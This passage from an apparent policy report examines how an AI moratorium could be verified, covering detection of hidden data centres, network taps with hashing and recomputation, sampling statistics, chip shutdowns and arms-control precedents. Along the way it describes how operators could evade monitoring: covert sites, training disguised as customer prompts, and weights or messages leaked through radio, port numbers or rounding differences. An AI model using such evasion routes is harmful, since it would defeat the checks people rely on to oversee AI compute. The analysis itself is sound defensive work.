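The Federation of American Scientists is more pessimistic about searching. It reports that analysts may be unable to find even data centres of 50 to 100 MW or more unless they already know the location, because the buildings can look too generic. This is consistent with Clymer's result, because recognising a data centre in a photograph is easier than finding one in a large country, where even a small rate of false alarms produces many wrong leads. Smaller sites also attract less press coverage, and Epoch AI warns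 in 404 Media's *researchers are hunting america for hidden datacenters* that those under 100 MW "could add up to significant levels of AI compute".

Whether it is enough to detect sites of 10 MW or more depends on the compute threshold. A site just too small to spot would need about eight years to reach the 10²⁷ FLOP limit in *A Narrow Path* and in Aguirre's proposal. A five-year halt would have ended by then, but a permanent ban would still be in force. The same site would exceed MIRI's limit in three days, so satellites cannot be used to enforce a threshold that low.

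### What imagery adds to company statements

The Federation of American Scientists tested imagery on two sites whose locations were public. In October 2024, Khazna announced that it had begun building a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. A satellite image from the previous day supports this, showing a marked-out perimeter and disturbed ground. On 21 April 2025, the company reported that the "steel structures" were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the visible steel frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but its schedule also slipped, from operation in the third quarter of 2025 to completion of an "initial project phase" in December 2026.

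The other site is Colossus, the data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, where xAI runs about 200,000 AI chips. The company had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs from a commissioned flight in spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October shows 12.

Imagery also gave a rough idea of how much power Colossus could use. Analysts inferred that one substation had a capacity of about 150 MW because it was about the same size as another for which the local utility had published that planned capacity. The utility's plans matched this inference. Estimates from the cooling equipment ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, while the published figure was 300 MW. An estimate this rough would expose an owner who declared only a tenth of a site's real capacity, but not one who left out a fifth.

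### Hiding a data centre under water

Seawater can cool a submerged data centre, so it needs no visible cooling equipment. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents this way. Such a cluster would draw 150 to 200 MW and occupy 75 to 100 capsules, spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed. Nobody has built anything close to that size underwater. Microsoft ran a sealed capsule of 864 servers, drawing 0.24 MW, off Orkney in Scotland from 2018 to 2020, and discontinued the project in 2024. The only current commercial operator is the Chinese company Highlander, whose partly submerged Shanghai facility was running at 2.3 MW in May 2026.

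Existing submarine cables can carry far more power than this, so the main obstacle is maintenance. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, training was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would be interrupted about every half hour. Repairs often involve unplugging a connector or cleaning dust off a fibre, which is simple on land but very difficult inside a sealed capsule on the seabed. A state could install many spare chips and links instead, but this would add to the project's cost and duration.

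Once the cluster was running, satellites would probably not notice its heat. The warming at the surface is roughly

warming = heat output ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × width of the cluster × depth of water that the heat mixes into).

Teague and colleagues assume a heat output of 200 MW, a heat capacity of 4 million joules per cubic metre per degree, a width of 100 metres and a mixing depth of 10 metres. A current of 0.17 metres per second would then limit the warming to 0.3°C, which is within the sea's natural variation. Coastal currents are usually faster, which would make the warming smaller. In a calm lake, even a 150 MW cluster spread over 300 metres would warm the surface by about 0.7°C, and by 2.4°C in summer, when the heat stays in the upper layer. A state trying to avoid detection would therefore have to build in rougher water.

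Listening works slightly better. The cluster's transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, and Teague and colleagues estimate that a floating microphone could detect them from 5 to 20 kilometres away. But territorial waters extend 22 kilometres from the coast, so a foreign navy would generally have to place the microphone inside them. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations make the same hum, and only a sonar survey of the seabed could show what was there. These ranges come from order-of-magnitude calculations, and nobody has measured them on a real cluster.

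The building work would be much more conspicuous. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which require the same kind of pressure hull as a seabed data centre. About 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle power cables. These ships carry transponders that broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can spot a ship that has switched its transponder off. Repair visits would also attract attention after construction. Teague and colleagues conclude that the seabed is an unlikely choice for a violator. A data centre in a disused mine or an ordinary-looking factory would be easier to build and much easier to maintain, since lorries can deliver the equipment and technicians can walk in.

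### The covert programme under a dam

In one branch of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* scenario, China runs a secret AI programme beneath a hydroelectric dam. The site would help hide the programme because the dam can supply power that never appears in a utility's records, and the river can carry away the heat. The programme has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, when the world has about 200 million and uses roughly half of them for AI research and development.

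Plan A predicts that a secret project would fail mainly because it would have too little compute, about 0.5% of what the legal projects use for research. It estimates that cutting research compute tenfold makes the runaway phase of AI progress about six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. According to the interview summary by Rodriguez and Cox, a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep pace. Plan A deliberately widens the gap by having legal developers advance mainly through more chips, because better algorithms could leak to the secret project and extra chips in monitored data centres could not.

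The planners also think somebody would very likely detect a project of this size, though they are less sure. They expect reliable lie detectors and audits that protect secrets to remove the remaining doubt by 2040. Neither technology exists yet in the form they need.

A follow-up to the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* acknowledges "substantial uncertainty" about covert projects and differing intuitions among team members. In the comments, a reader quotes the plan's estimate that a competent Chinese effort, begun a year before the deal, could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, three times the size of the programme under the dam, although this figure does not account for later detection.

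Plan A's main argument works only if legal AI keeps improving. Under a halt, legal projects stop advancing, so a secret project doesn't have to keep up with them. With 500,000 H100-equivalents, it would pass MIRI's training limit in less than an hour and a half. A permanent ban also gives it unlimited time, whereas Plan A aims to finish before a hidden programme could catch up. A halt therefore depends on detecting secret projects, while in Plan A detection can be a secondary safeguard.

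### People who know

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats satellite images as a supplement, because a determined state can evade them, and relies more on people involved in the work, who could report a violation. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 names 287 contributors, Meta's on Llama 3 names 529 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini names 1,254. These lists probably leave out many other potential witnesses, such as construction workers, maintenance staff and employees of suppliers. Suppliers' records can help too, since a data centre needs many specialised components besides its chips.

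A whistleblower programme could let employees see, in confidence, some of what their employer has declared. An engineer whose workplace was missing from the list would recognise the violation. Baker and colleagues also suggest anonymous reporting, financial rewards and regular in-person meetings between staff and inspectors, which would make it harder for a government to silence people. Potential informants would need legal protection. Inspectors could interview staff on a narrow, agreed set of questions and look for inconsistencies.

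Intelligence agencies can recruit informants or break into computers without the other side's consent. States with weaker agencies could rely on the United States and China to watch each other, since each has a strong interest in catching the other cheating.

The more people know about a secret site, and the longer a moratorium lasts, the more likely it is that someone will reveal the site. Suppose each person who knows has a 1% chance of revealing it in a given year, independently of the others. With 300 people, the chance that at least one does so within a year is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. With 30 people, it is about 26% in one year but reaches 95% over ten years.

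The assumption of independence is optimistic, because a government would choose loyal people and watch them closely, and fear of punishment could keep all of them quiet at once. For this reason, Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective these methods would be. They also warn that AI is reducing the number of engineers a project needs, though people may still have to build and repair the data centre. But relying on people requires little new technology, which is a great advantage because governments could start quickly.

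### Why independent sources combine well

Combining several imperfect sources improves the chance of finding an undeclared data centre. Suppose satellites have a 50% chance of missing a particular site, electricity records 60% and human sources 70%. These percentages are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones. If the misses are independent, the chance that all three miss the site is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 21%. The chance that at least one reveals it is therefore 79%, compared with 50% for satellites alone. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) compares the principle to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another.

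The gain depends on the sources failing for different reasons. A second satellite adds little if a disguised roof hides the site from both. Koopmanschap and Barten describe imagery and electricity records as independent, which is reasonable for a site that nobody has tried to hide. But a state can evade both by putting its chips in a mine and generating its own power. In the example above, that raises the chance of missing the site from 21% to 70%, because only the human sources remain.

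Human sources complement sensors because hiding a data centre from sensors tends to involve more people. Baker and colleagues point out that an underwater site might be hidden from satellites, but building it could require one of the few companies with experience of such sites, whose employees could talk. Digging out a mine or disguising a factory also takes extra workers. To limit witnesses, a violator would have to build something smaller or simpler, and a simpler site above ground is easier for satellites to find.

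## Checking what declared data centres compute

Declaring a data centre discloses where its chips are but not what they are doing. The MIRI agreement would let people keep using existing models, so many declared sites would stay busy, and the same chips can run a chatbot service or a banned training run. The operator could let inspectors examine its machines, but these hold model weights, customers' conversations and, at some sites, military secrets, which no government would show to a rival.

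A checking system therefore has to work even though the verifier must assume that the operator and its government are working together to hide a banned run, and the operator must assume that the verifier has come to steal the weights.

### Taps, hashes and a sealed room

Naci Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, describes a complete system that operators could fit to existing AI hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, by Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), specifies the system's central device. The system would record everything that enters or leaves a group of chips, in a form the verifier cannot read, so that a random sample can be examined later.

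The operator first arranges its chips in groups that can reach the outside world only through monitored cables. For a service such as a chatbot, a group could be a few hundred chips. A network tap on each monitored cable copies the traffic, converts it into hashes, and immediately sends them to the verifier. Hashes are short digital fingerprints that change if the data change but do not reveal the data. The data stay with the operator, who must store them and record which request or file each run of hashes belongs to.

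Later, the verifier picks hashes at random. The operator must feed the matching data into a sealed computer room, where machines check that the data produce the same hashes. The machines then rerun the recorded work with the declared model and settings (recomputation) and compare the results. Software checks whether the work was allowed, for example by looking up the model on an approved list. The verifier learns only whether the sample passed and, if not, which hashes failed.

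An operator fails the check outright if it cannot produce the data or if the data do not match the hash. A different result from the recomputation is more ambiguous, because the operator may have lied about the work or the equipment may have malfunctioned.

### Avoiding chips that both sides must trust

Cankaya advises against trying to build the taps and the sealed room from chips that both governments have approved, even though this equipment handles the operator's secrets. Researchers have built sabotaged chips by altering only the chemical treatment of the silicon, a change that adds no circuitry and is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms controllers spent three decades trying to develop electronics that both sides could trust and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

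The design instead has each side watch the other's equipment. The verifier supplies the tap, and a passive splitter sends the operator a copy of everything the tap transmits. The operator calculates the same hashes from its own records to confirm that nothing else has left the building. A simple splitter is two glass fibres fused together, which either side can examine under a microscope. The sealed room contains at least three sets of computers, one trusted by each side and one by a third party. All receive the same data, and no result leaves until they agree.

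Hashes could still reveal secrets if each covered too little data. Suppose one hash covered a single token, the word fragment that a language model produces at each step. A typical model has about 200,000 possible tokens, so the verifier could hash all of them in advance and find the one that matches. Hashing a hundred network frames together removes the problem.

The operator could also hide messages in the routine parts of network traffic. A sender who chooses between port numbers 5000 and 5001 transmits one bit per connection, or about 10 megabytes a day at 1,000 connections a second. Cankaya and colleagues' device overwrites such fields with random numbers that the two sides generate jointly, and releases the traffic on a fixed schedule so that its timing reveals very little.

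The location of the sealed room is a political choice. *Verification for International AI Governance* proposes a neutral data centre that the parties jointly build, maintain and secure. Cankaya would put a small room, perhaps only three racks, inside each monitored facility, so that confidential data never leave the facility, even in encrypted form. A shared centre would leave fewer rooms to guard, but every operator would have to send its confidential data there.

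### Training that never leaves the building

Taps at the edge of a group of chips are meant to stop the operator from extracting the results of training, but they do not directly detect training inside the group. A group of 300 H100s would reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 96 days without exchanging any data with neighbouring groups. It would need training data, but Cankaya and colleagues do not restrict incoming data, and an operator could disguise the training data as customers' prompts.

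Anyone smuggling out the finished model would then have to use a route the taps don't cover, such as radio signals or the power line. Cankaya thinks shielding and jamming can hold such leaks below a few kilobits per second but not eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to smuggle out. But a short answer from the model would take only seconds to send, so people outside could still consult a banned model that never left the building.

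The verifier therefore also has to account for the chips' time. If the work that passed inspection would have kept the chips fully occupied, they had no capacity for anything else. Power meters can provide a rough estimate of the site's total computation to compare with the inspected work. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* sets a target of at most 10% error in estimating computation from power use. At a site with 200,000 H100s, a 10% error equals the computation of 20,000 chips, which could reach MIRI's limit in about 35 hours.

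In another check, the verifier fills all spare memory with random data, then asks for randomly chosen pieces at unpredictable moments. If the answers come back fast enough, the data are still there and leave no room for a hidden model. Cankaya estimates that filling a group's working memory would take tens of minutes, and filling its built-in drives several hours. In an early hardware test, wiping a single rack took about 24 hours and reportedly left more than 100 terabytes untouched.

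### How many records to check

Random sampling works because the required number of checks does not grow with the size of the data centre. Suppose a fraction f of the records are false. One random check misses them with probability 1 − f, and n independent checks all miss them with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The probability of catching at least one false record is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 1% of the records are false, a verifier who checks 300 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false record, as with the random return requests for chips. If only 0.1% are false, the chance falls to 26%, and the verifier needs to check about 3,000 records to reach 95%.

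A cheater's best response is to keep the share of false records small by spreading the work over time. A site with 200,000 H100s at 40% utilisation performs about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year, and a run at MIRI's limit would be 0.04% of that. If the share of false records matched the run's share of the computing, the verifier would need about 7,500 checks over the year, or roughly 20 a day, for a 95% chance of catching one. That is a tiny sample of the 17 billion requests that Cankaya estimates a fleet of this size might answer daily.

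The formula assumes that hidden work leaves false records and that checking a false record always exposes it. A training run that sends nothing past the taps may leave no false records. In that case, extra sampling will not help, and only the accounting for chip time can reveal the run.

Repeating an audit raises the chance of catching a violation. *Fides*, an open-source program that simulates this kind of audit, modelled a device that hid one training step in each period of declared inference. Each audit had about a 46% chance of catching it, and ten audits raised the chance above 99.7%. The simulation used synthetic traffic, so it tests the statistics and the cryptography but not whether an audit could recognise training in a real data centre.

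### Deterrence and honest errors

The system does not have to make cheating impossible. A government that signed the agreement and cheats in secret wants to remain undiscovered, so it has to succeed every time, while the verifier needs to catch it only once. Cankaya takes the condition for deterrence from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell:

probability of detection × penalty > gain from cheating.

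To deter a violation, the penalty has to be only slightly larger than the gain if detection is 95% likely, but nearly four times the gain if detection is 26% likely. The threat of a penalty won't deter a government that expects a secret AI system to make it too powerful to punish. Verification then has to catch the project early enough for others to stop it.

Honest errors can also make checks fail. Cankaya notes that a verifier cannot tell from a failed hash whether the cause was cheating, a cosmic ray that flipped a bit or a mistake in the evaluation software. Suppose innocent faults spoil 0.1% of records. By the same formula, 300 checks would flag an honest site 26% of the time, and 3,000 checks would flag it 95% of the time. The agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every flag as a violation, but detection would carry no penalty if operators could explain every flag as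 a malfunction. Deterrence depends on the probability that other governments conclude the operator cheated and act on it, which can be far lower than the probability of a flag.

One response is to judge the total number of flags instead of reacting to each one. With an innocent fault rate of 0.1%, 3,000 checks should produce about three flags. If the operator also falsified 1% of its records, the checks would produce about 33, which would be hard to attribute to innocent faults. If it falsified only 0.05%, they would produce four or five, which the verifier could not distinguish from chance. The innocent fault rate therefore limits how small a violation the verifier can prove.

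Cankaya wants the parties to test the system for typical false alarms before they rely on it, and to agree on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that ends in a finding of either error or malice. The draft does not settle that procedure or what an investigation would involve.

### Repeating a computation exactly

Recomputation itself causes false alarms. Computers keep only a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. AI chips add thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the hardware, the software and how many requests the chips are processing at once. Occasionally, a difference in the last digit changes which word a model produces.

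If a verifier tolerates small differences, a dishonest operator can hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could escape this way even with good checks. For 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that is 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. They consider it by far the largest remaining leak through the device. The estimate assumes that the site is running at full capacity and that the operator controls every answer.

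Exact repetition would close this gap. The operator would have to record the type of chip, the exact weights, how it divided the model among chips, the software versions and the number of requests in each batch. Only the batch size changes while the service is running. Software can then imitate the original chip's rounding on different hardware. Cankaya has demonstrated this with a model of four billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), which is small by current standards. The Chinese company DeepSeek has released software that makes a much larger model's output repeatable, reportedly with little loss of speed.

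Training is harder to repeat than inference. Each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so a rounding difference carries forward into every later step, and an honest rerun can end with different weights. The verifier can limit the drift by rerunning only part of the job. The operator saves the weights at intervals and submits their hashes, and the verifier repeats a randomly chosen stretch between two saved copies. However, an operator may design code or data specifically to pass partial reruns, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

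Reruns also take longer for larger training runs. Repeating a thousandth of a 10²⁴ FLOP run would take 16 H100s about two days. The same fraction of a 10²⁷ FLOP run would take them about five years, so the verifier would need to rerun much shorter stretches or use a much larger sealed room. Because a big training run also spreads across many groups of chips, either the monitored boundary has to surround the whole cluster or taps have to handle the far heavier traffic between its chips.

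A strict halt avoids most of this work because it allows no large training runs, leaving only smaller licensed ones to check. Under Plan A, large-scale training continues within a limit that rises over time, so verifiers would have to monitor the world's biggest runs. *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's proposal would also require checks on training, since both allow licensed runs of up to 10²⁷ FLOP.

### Other ways to measure the work

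Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Three depend on people, and three are technical: security features inside the chip, network taps, and sensors that measure quantities such as power. The researchers believe that each layer could verify compliance on its own if fully developed, but today an operator could probably get round all three technical ones. Their analysis also concerns projects that use thousands of chips for several months, whereas a run at MIRI's limit needs only a thousand chips for one month.

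The methods differ greatly in readiness and in whose hardware the parties must trust.

| Method | Readiness | Whose hardware the parties must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research; no working prototype | The chip's designer and manufacturer |
| Confidential computing | Available on some leading chips | The chip's designer and manufacturer |
| Power measurement | Usable now for rough estimates | Meters that both sides can inspect |
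| Network taps and recomputation | Parts exist; pilots under way | Each side's own computers, plus simple optics that both inspect |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Demonstrated on models of 13 billion parameters | No shared hardware for the proof, but taps to link it to the cluster |

A counter inside the chip would measure training most directly. Ansari describes a proposal to spread 10,000 tiny security blocks across a chip. Each block would use up an allowance as the chip works and need a new licence to continue. Together, the blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, but its designers built them to find software faults, and anyone who controls the chip's internal software can access them.

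Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure counters, and that another four years would pass before enough chips had them. A five-year halt would be over by then, but a permanent ban could eventually rely on them. China would also have to trust counters in American-designed chips, and the United States would have to trust those in Huawei's. According to *Verification for International AI Governance*, nobody can check the entire structure of an advanced chip without destroying it.

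Confidential computing keeps data secret while a chip processes it and lets the chip certify what software it ran. It faces the same objection, but the Oxford paper *Verification for International AI Governance* still sees it as a possible way to start quickly, because some leading chips already have it. The paper suggests using it alongside network hardware, so that a flaw in one would not defeat both.

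Inspectors can measure power and network activity without access to the content of the computation. In one set of experiments that Ansari cites, software used such data to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. The operators were cooperating, and nobody has systematically tested what happens when they disguise the work. Ansari found no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. These measurements are better suited to choosing which records to examine than to proving a violation.

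A zero-knowledge proof lets a verifier confirm that a calculation gave a stated result without seeing the private data behind it. It would replace the sealed room but not the taps. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one chip to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. That is slow, but still useful if the verifier checks only a sample. A hundred such chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day, enough to show with 95% confidence that no more than 0.028% of a site's inference broke the rules. For a model a hundred times larger, each proof would take about ten times as much computation, if the scaling seen so far continues.

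However, these systems work with whole numbers, while AI chips work with rounded decimals. Reproducing a chip's exact rounding inside a proof is an open problem. A proof can also confirm only that the declared calculation took place, not that the chips did nothing else.

### Cost and readiness

*Verification for International AI Governance* rates rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. It suggests that engineers could design, build and deploy devices outside the chip in as little as several months, while new features inside it would take several years. It does not estimate what the network-based scheme would cost at full scale and leaves that question to further research.

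Cankaya aims for a monitoring system that costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Storage looks affordable. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a site with 100,000 chips might send out 1,260 petabytes of data in a year. At early 2026 prices, drives to hold one copy would cost about €22.5 million, under 1% of the cost of such a site. This estimate assumes very wasteful data formats, so the true storage cost could be much lower. The estimate does not include the taps, the sealed rooms or the guards.

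The engineering is much less advanced than the designs. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company's pilot, which combines network taps and recomputation on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The company has graded progress on 17 pieces of engineering that the AI 2040 scheme needs. *Fides* lists only four as active, though its totals for each grade add up to 18.

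According to Lucid Computing's account of Amodo Design's grades, the algorithms for recomputation have advanced significantly, but most of the work needed to turn them into a secure system has not. The areas rated "not on track" include the security of the recomputation servers, the reporting of results, assurance that taps are correctly installed, and physical security and audits. Independent experts had not started trying to defeat recomputation. These gaps matter more than slow algorithms would, because an operator can bypass even a perfect recomputation system if the tap is on the wrong cable.

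Lucid Computing is trying to close some of the gaps with an 18-month trial at a government-funded research institute in Europe. It is fitting equipment to two servers with eight H100s each, which will continue their normal work. The institute's specialists will then attack the system using a plan that Lucid Computing does not see beforehand, and the results will be public even if the system fails. The company says that the equipment is not good enough for a treaty and that nobody has worked out how to expand from two servers to a hundred thousand chips.

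Few people work on this. Cankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, reports on a workshop of about 40 participants who mostly agreed on a basic design but found the field short of money and skilled engineers. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes a larger meeting in May 2026, with more than 100 researchers and engineers. The Berkeley group also found that mainland China had essentially no community working on AI verification for treaties. This is a serious weakness because the design depends on each side building and trusting its own computers. American engineers can finish their half, but Chinese engineers would have to build the other half or at least test it thoroughly.

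### Switching off what cannot be checked

If an agreement took effect before the equipment was ready, operators could switch off the chips whose work nobody could check. Verifying that chips are off is much easier than verifying what they compute. 1,000 H100s need a megawatt, which is easily lost in the ordinary variation of a working site that draws 100 MW. A simple meter would clearly show that extra megawatt at a site that has shut down and is running only lighting and security equipment. Ansari notes that researchers have proposed electricity monitoring to verify that chip factories have closed.

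A convincing shutdown would involve disconnecting the grid supply and backup generators, sealing the switchgear and installing meters that both sides can inspect. Inspectors would also have to check that the chips stayed in place, because the meters would read zero even if the chips had been moved elsewhere. They could seal the racks, compare serial numbers with the registry and occasionally power up a few randomly chosen chips to test their secret keys.

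A shutdown could be partial, with operators running only the groups of chips that verifiers can check. They could also cut the cables between small groups of chips. Sixteen isolated H100s can still run many existing models but would need about five years to reach MIRI's limit. Inspectors would then have to look for hidden connections, which is simpler than interpreting the traffic on permitted ones.

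Shutting down those chips stops whatever work they were doing. Because an idle data centre earns nothing, operators have a reason to accept taps, but also a reason to lobby against the agreement. In a temporary halt, shutdown could cover the months or years that engineers need to finish the monitoring system, and the chips would remain available afterwards. Under a permanent ban, destroying the chips makes more sense than guarding them indefinitely, because there would be no planned date for using them again and anyone who broke the seals could restart them within days.

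## Human inspectors and the record of arms control

The equipment for checking AI chips is unfinished, but governments have used human inspectors to check each other's weapons for more than sixty years. Some treaties let the parties inspect each other, while others set up a new organisation or give the work to an existing one.

### Watching a factory gate

In December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a class of ground-launched missiles, including the Soviet SS-20. The SS-25, an intercontinental missile, stayed legal. A plant in the closed city of Votkinsk that had assembled SS-20s was now assembling SS-25s. The two missiles had similar first stages and canisters, so the Americans wanted proof that no SS-20 was leaving the plant disguised as an SS-25.

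The solution, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, was to station up to 30 American inspectors beside the plant for up to 13 years. They watched the gates around the clock and could patrol the perimeter but not go inside. They could weigh and measure any departing railcar large and heavy enough to hold a banned missile, and an X-ray machine called CargoScan would show the missile in its canister. The second stage of an SS-20 was 2.87 metres long and the second stage of an SS-25 was 3.07 metres, so a difference of 20 centimetres could expose a violation.

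The inspectors could also choose a missile at random eight times a year and look inside its open canister. If the plant had shipped 80 missiles a year and eight were banned (both numbers are invented), these checks alone would have had about a 59% chance of exposing at least one banned missile.

The Soviet Union received the same rights at a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile. Installing the equipment took longer than posting the inspectors. CargoScan, an X-ray machine, was still not operational a year after the treaty took effect, partly because Soviet officials had to approve its technical documents. In March 1990, the two sides quarrelled over whether it was ready. The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* calls the dispute a rare low point in the treaty's operation. CargoScan was much simpler than the network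 taps and sealed rooms that AI verification would need.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure in the INF system. However, according to NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*, the inspections ended in 2001, and the United States raised concerns about Russian violations from at least 2013 until it left the treaty in 2019. The evidence presumably came from American intelligence rather than on-site inspectors.

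### A treaty organisation and a standing agency

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Members declare their weapons and the plants that made them. The OPCW's roughly 100 inspectors, who are international civil servants, check the declarations and confirm the destruction. The world's declared stockpile totalled 72,304 tonnes, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025). The United States, the last country with a declared stockpile, finished destroying it in 2023.

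The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957, but most of its inspection work comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise never to make them and accept the agency's checks. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari report in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. That averages little more than two per facility, so the agency relies on cameras and seals between visits.

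The IAEA's method resembles bookkeeping. Each country declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors measure the material, compare it with the accounts and check that each facility's layout matches its description. To find secret facilities, the agency depends heavily on tips from national intelligence services, which it combines with its own more limited information before investigating a suspect site.

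### What 99 mechanisms have in common

Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre keeps a database of arms control agreements. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues analysed 99 mechanisms for verifying compliance in 31 agreements from 1959 to 2015. (Andersson Sundén and colleagues count 33 agreements for the same 99 mechanisms.) The database codes each mechanism by who inspects, how much access they get and what the inspection is for. Purposes include checking an initial declaration, checking an update, answering a challenge and confirming that a party has completed an obligation.

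In bilateral agreements, the parties themselves run 58 of the 61 mechanisms, or 95%. In multilateral agreements, the parties run 53%, organisations created by the treaty run 26%, and existing outside bodies run 21%.

The 95% figure is unsurprising because two governments can easily arrange to inspect each other, but mutual inspection among 100 members would involve 4,950 pairs of countries. A neutral organisation avoids this problem. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that its findings are harder for an accused government to dismiss as politically motivated.

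The type of inspector also affects what inspections cover. Institutions tend to get access to wider areas, while the parties' own inspectors look more closely at particular items. Institutions also use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as the parties do. All ten clauses that forbid interference with national technical means, such as satellites, and all seven that forbid concealment from them are in bilateral treaties. A moratorium with many members would have to add such clauses, because satellites would be much less useful without them, but the data contain no multilateral precedent.

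In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored the same centre's agreements from 0 to 100 on how intensive their verification is. The score combines six features and gives the most weight to the number of mechanisms and the depth of access.

| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I (US and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons) | 58.69 |
| New START (its successor) | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 |
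| 2015 nuclear deal with Iran | 48.82 |
| Open Skies (observation flights) | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 |

The top three are all agreements between Washington and Moscow. Wan and colleagues conclude that multilateral agreements get weaker verification even for equally dangerous weapons, and that political conditions explain the outliers better than danger does. The Iran deal is an exception in that several powers negotiated it, but it restricted only one country. The scores depend on the researchers' chosen weights, and they measure what a treaty provides for, not how many violations anyone caught. They still support starting with the United States and China, as both the MIRI agreement and Plan A propose.

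### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could detect underground explosions but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so inspectors would need to visit the sites of some events. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses the dispute to argue that "adequate" verification is a political judgement. Scientists could describe the uncertainty but could not determine how much of it a government should accept.

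If 50 suspicious events occur each year, one of them is a secret test, and inspectors choose events at random, three inspections have a 6% chance of finding the test and seven have a 14% chance. If five of the 50 are tests, the chances of finding at least one rise to 28% and 55%. Whether the four extra inspections matter depends on how much a country would gain from one undetected test, or from five. Real inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious events, but a cheating country would try to make its tests look ordinary.

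Opponents of a nuclear test ban argued that a country could hide a test by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity, which would muffle the seismic signal. The effect was real, but using it depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents assumed it would be easy, supporters stressed how difficult it was, and both could cite technical evidence.

The negotiations also stalled on inspection procedures and treaty language, and they produced no comprehensive ban. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspections.

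The same argument could weaken an AI moratorium. Negotiators who could not agree on inspecting small data centres might exclude them, as the 1963 test ban excluded underground tests. Governments would also have good reason to accept less uncertainty about compliance than they did in 1963, because a single hidden training run could produce the system that the moratorium exists to prevent, while one more nuclear test usually improves an arsenal only slightly.

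### What inspectors missed

Before 1991, the IAEA regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear facilities and reported no diversion of material. After the Gulf War that year, inspectors with much wider powers uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, where the agency had been checking declared material. The older inspection system focused on what countries declared. Baker reports that it repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities, although every secret programme it missed was discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon. Governments responded to Iraq by strengthening the system with Additional Protocols, agreements between individual countries and the IAEA that make it politically much easier for the agency to inspect suspect sites.

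The Soviet biological weapons programme faced no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then greatly expanded its weapons work, much of it under the cover of civilian research. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the programme's true scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. The treaty still has no inspectorate. Daley attributes this partly to disputes over commercial secrets and biodefence, and partly to the technology, because the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a weapon.

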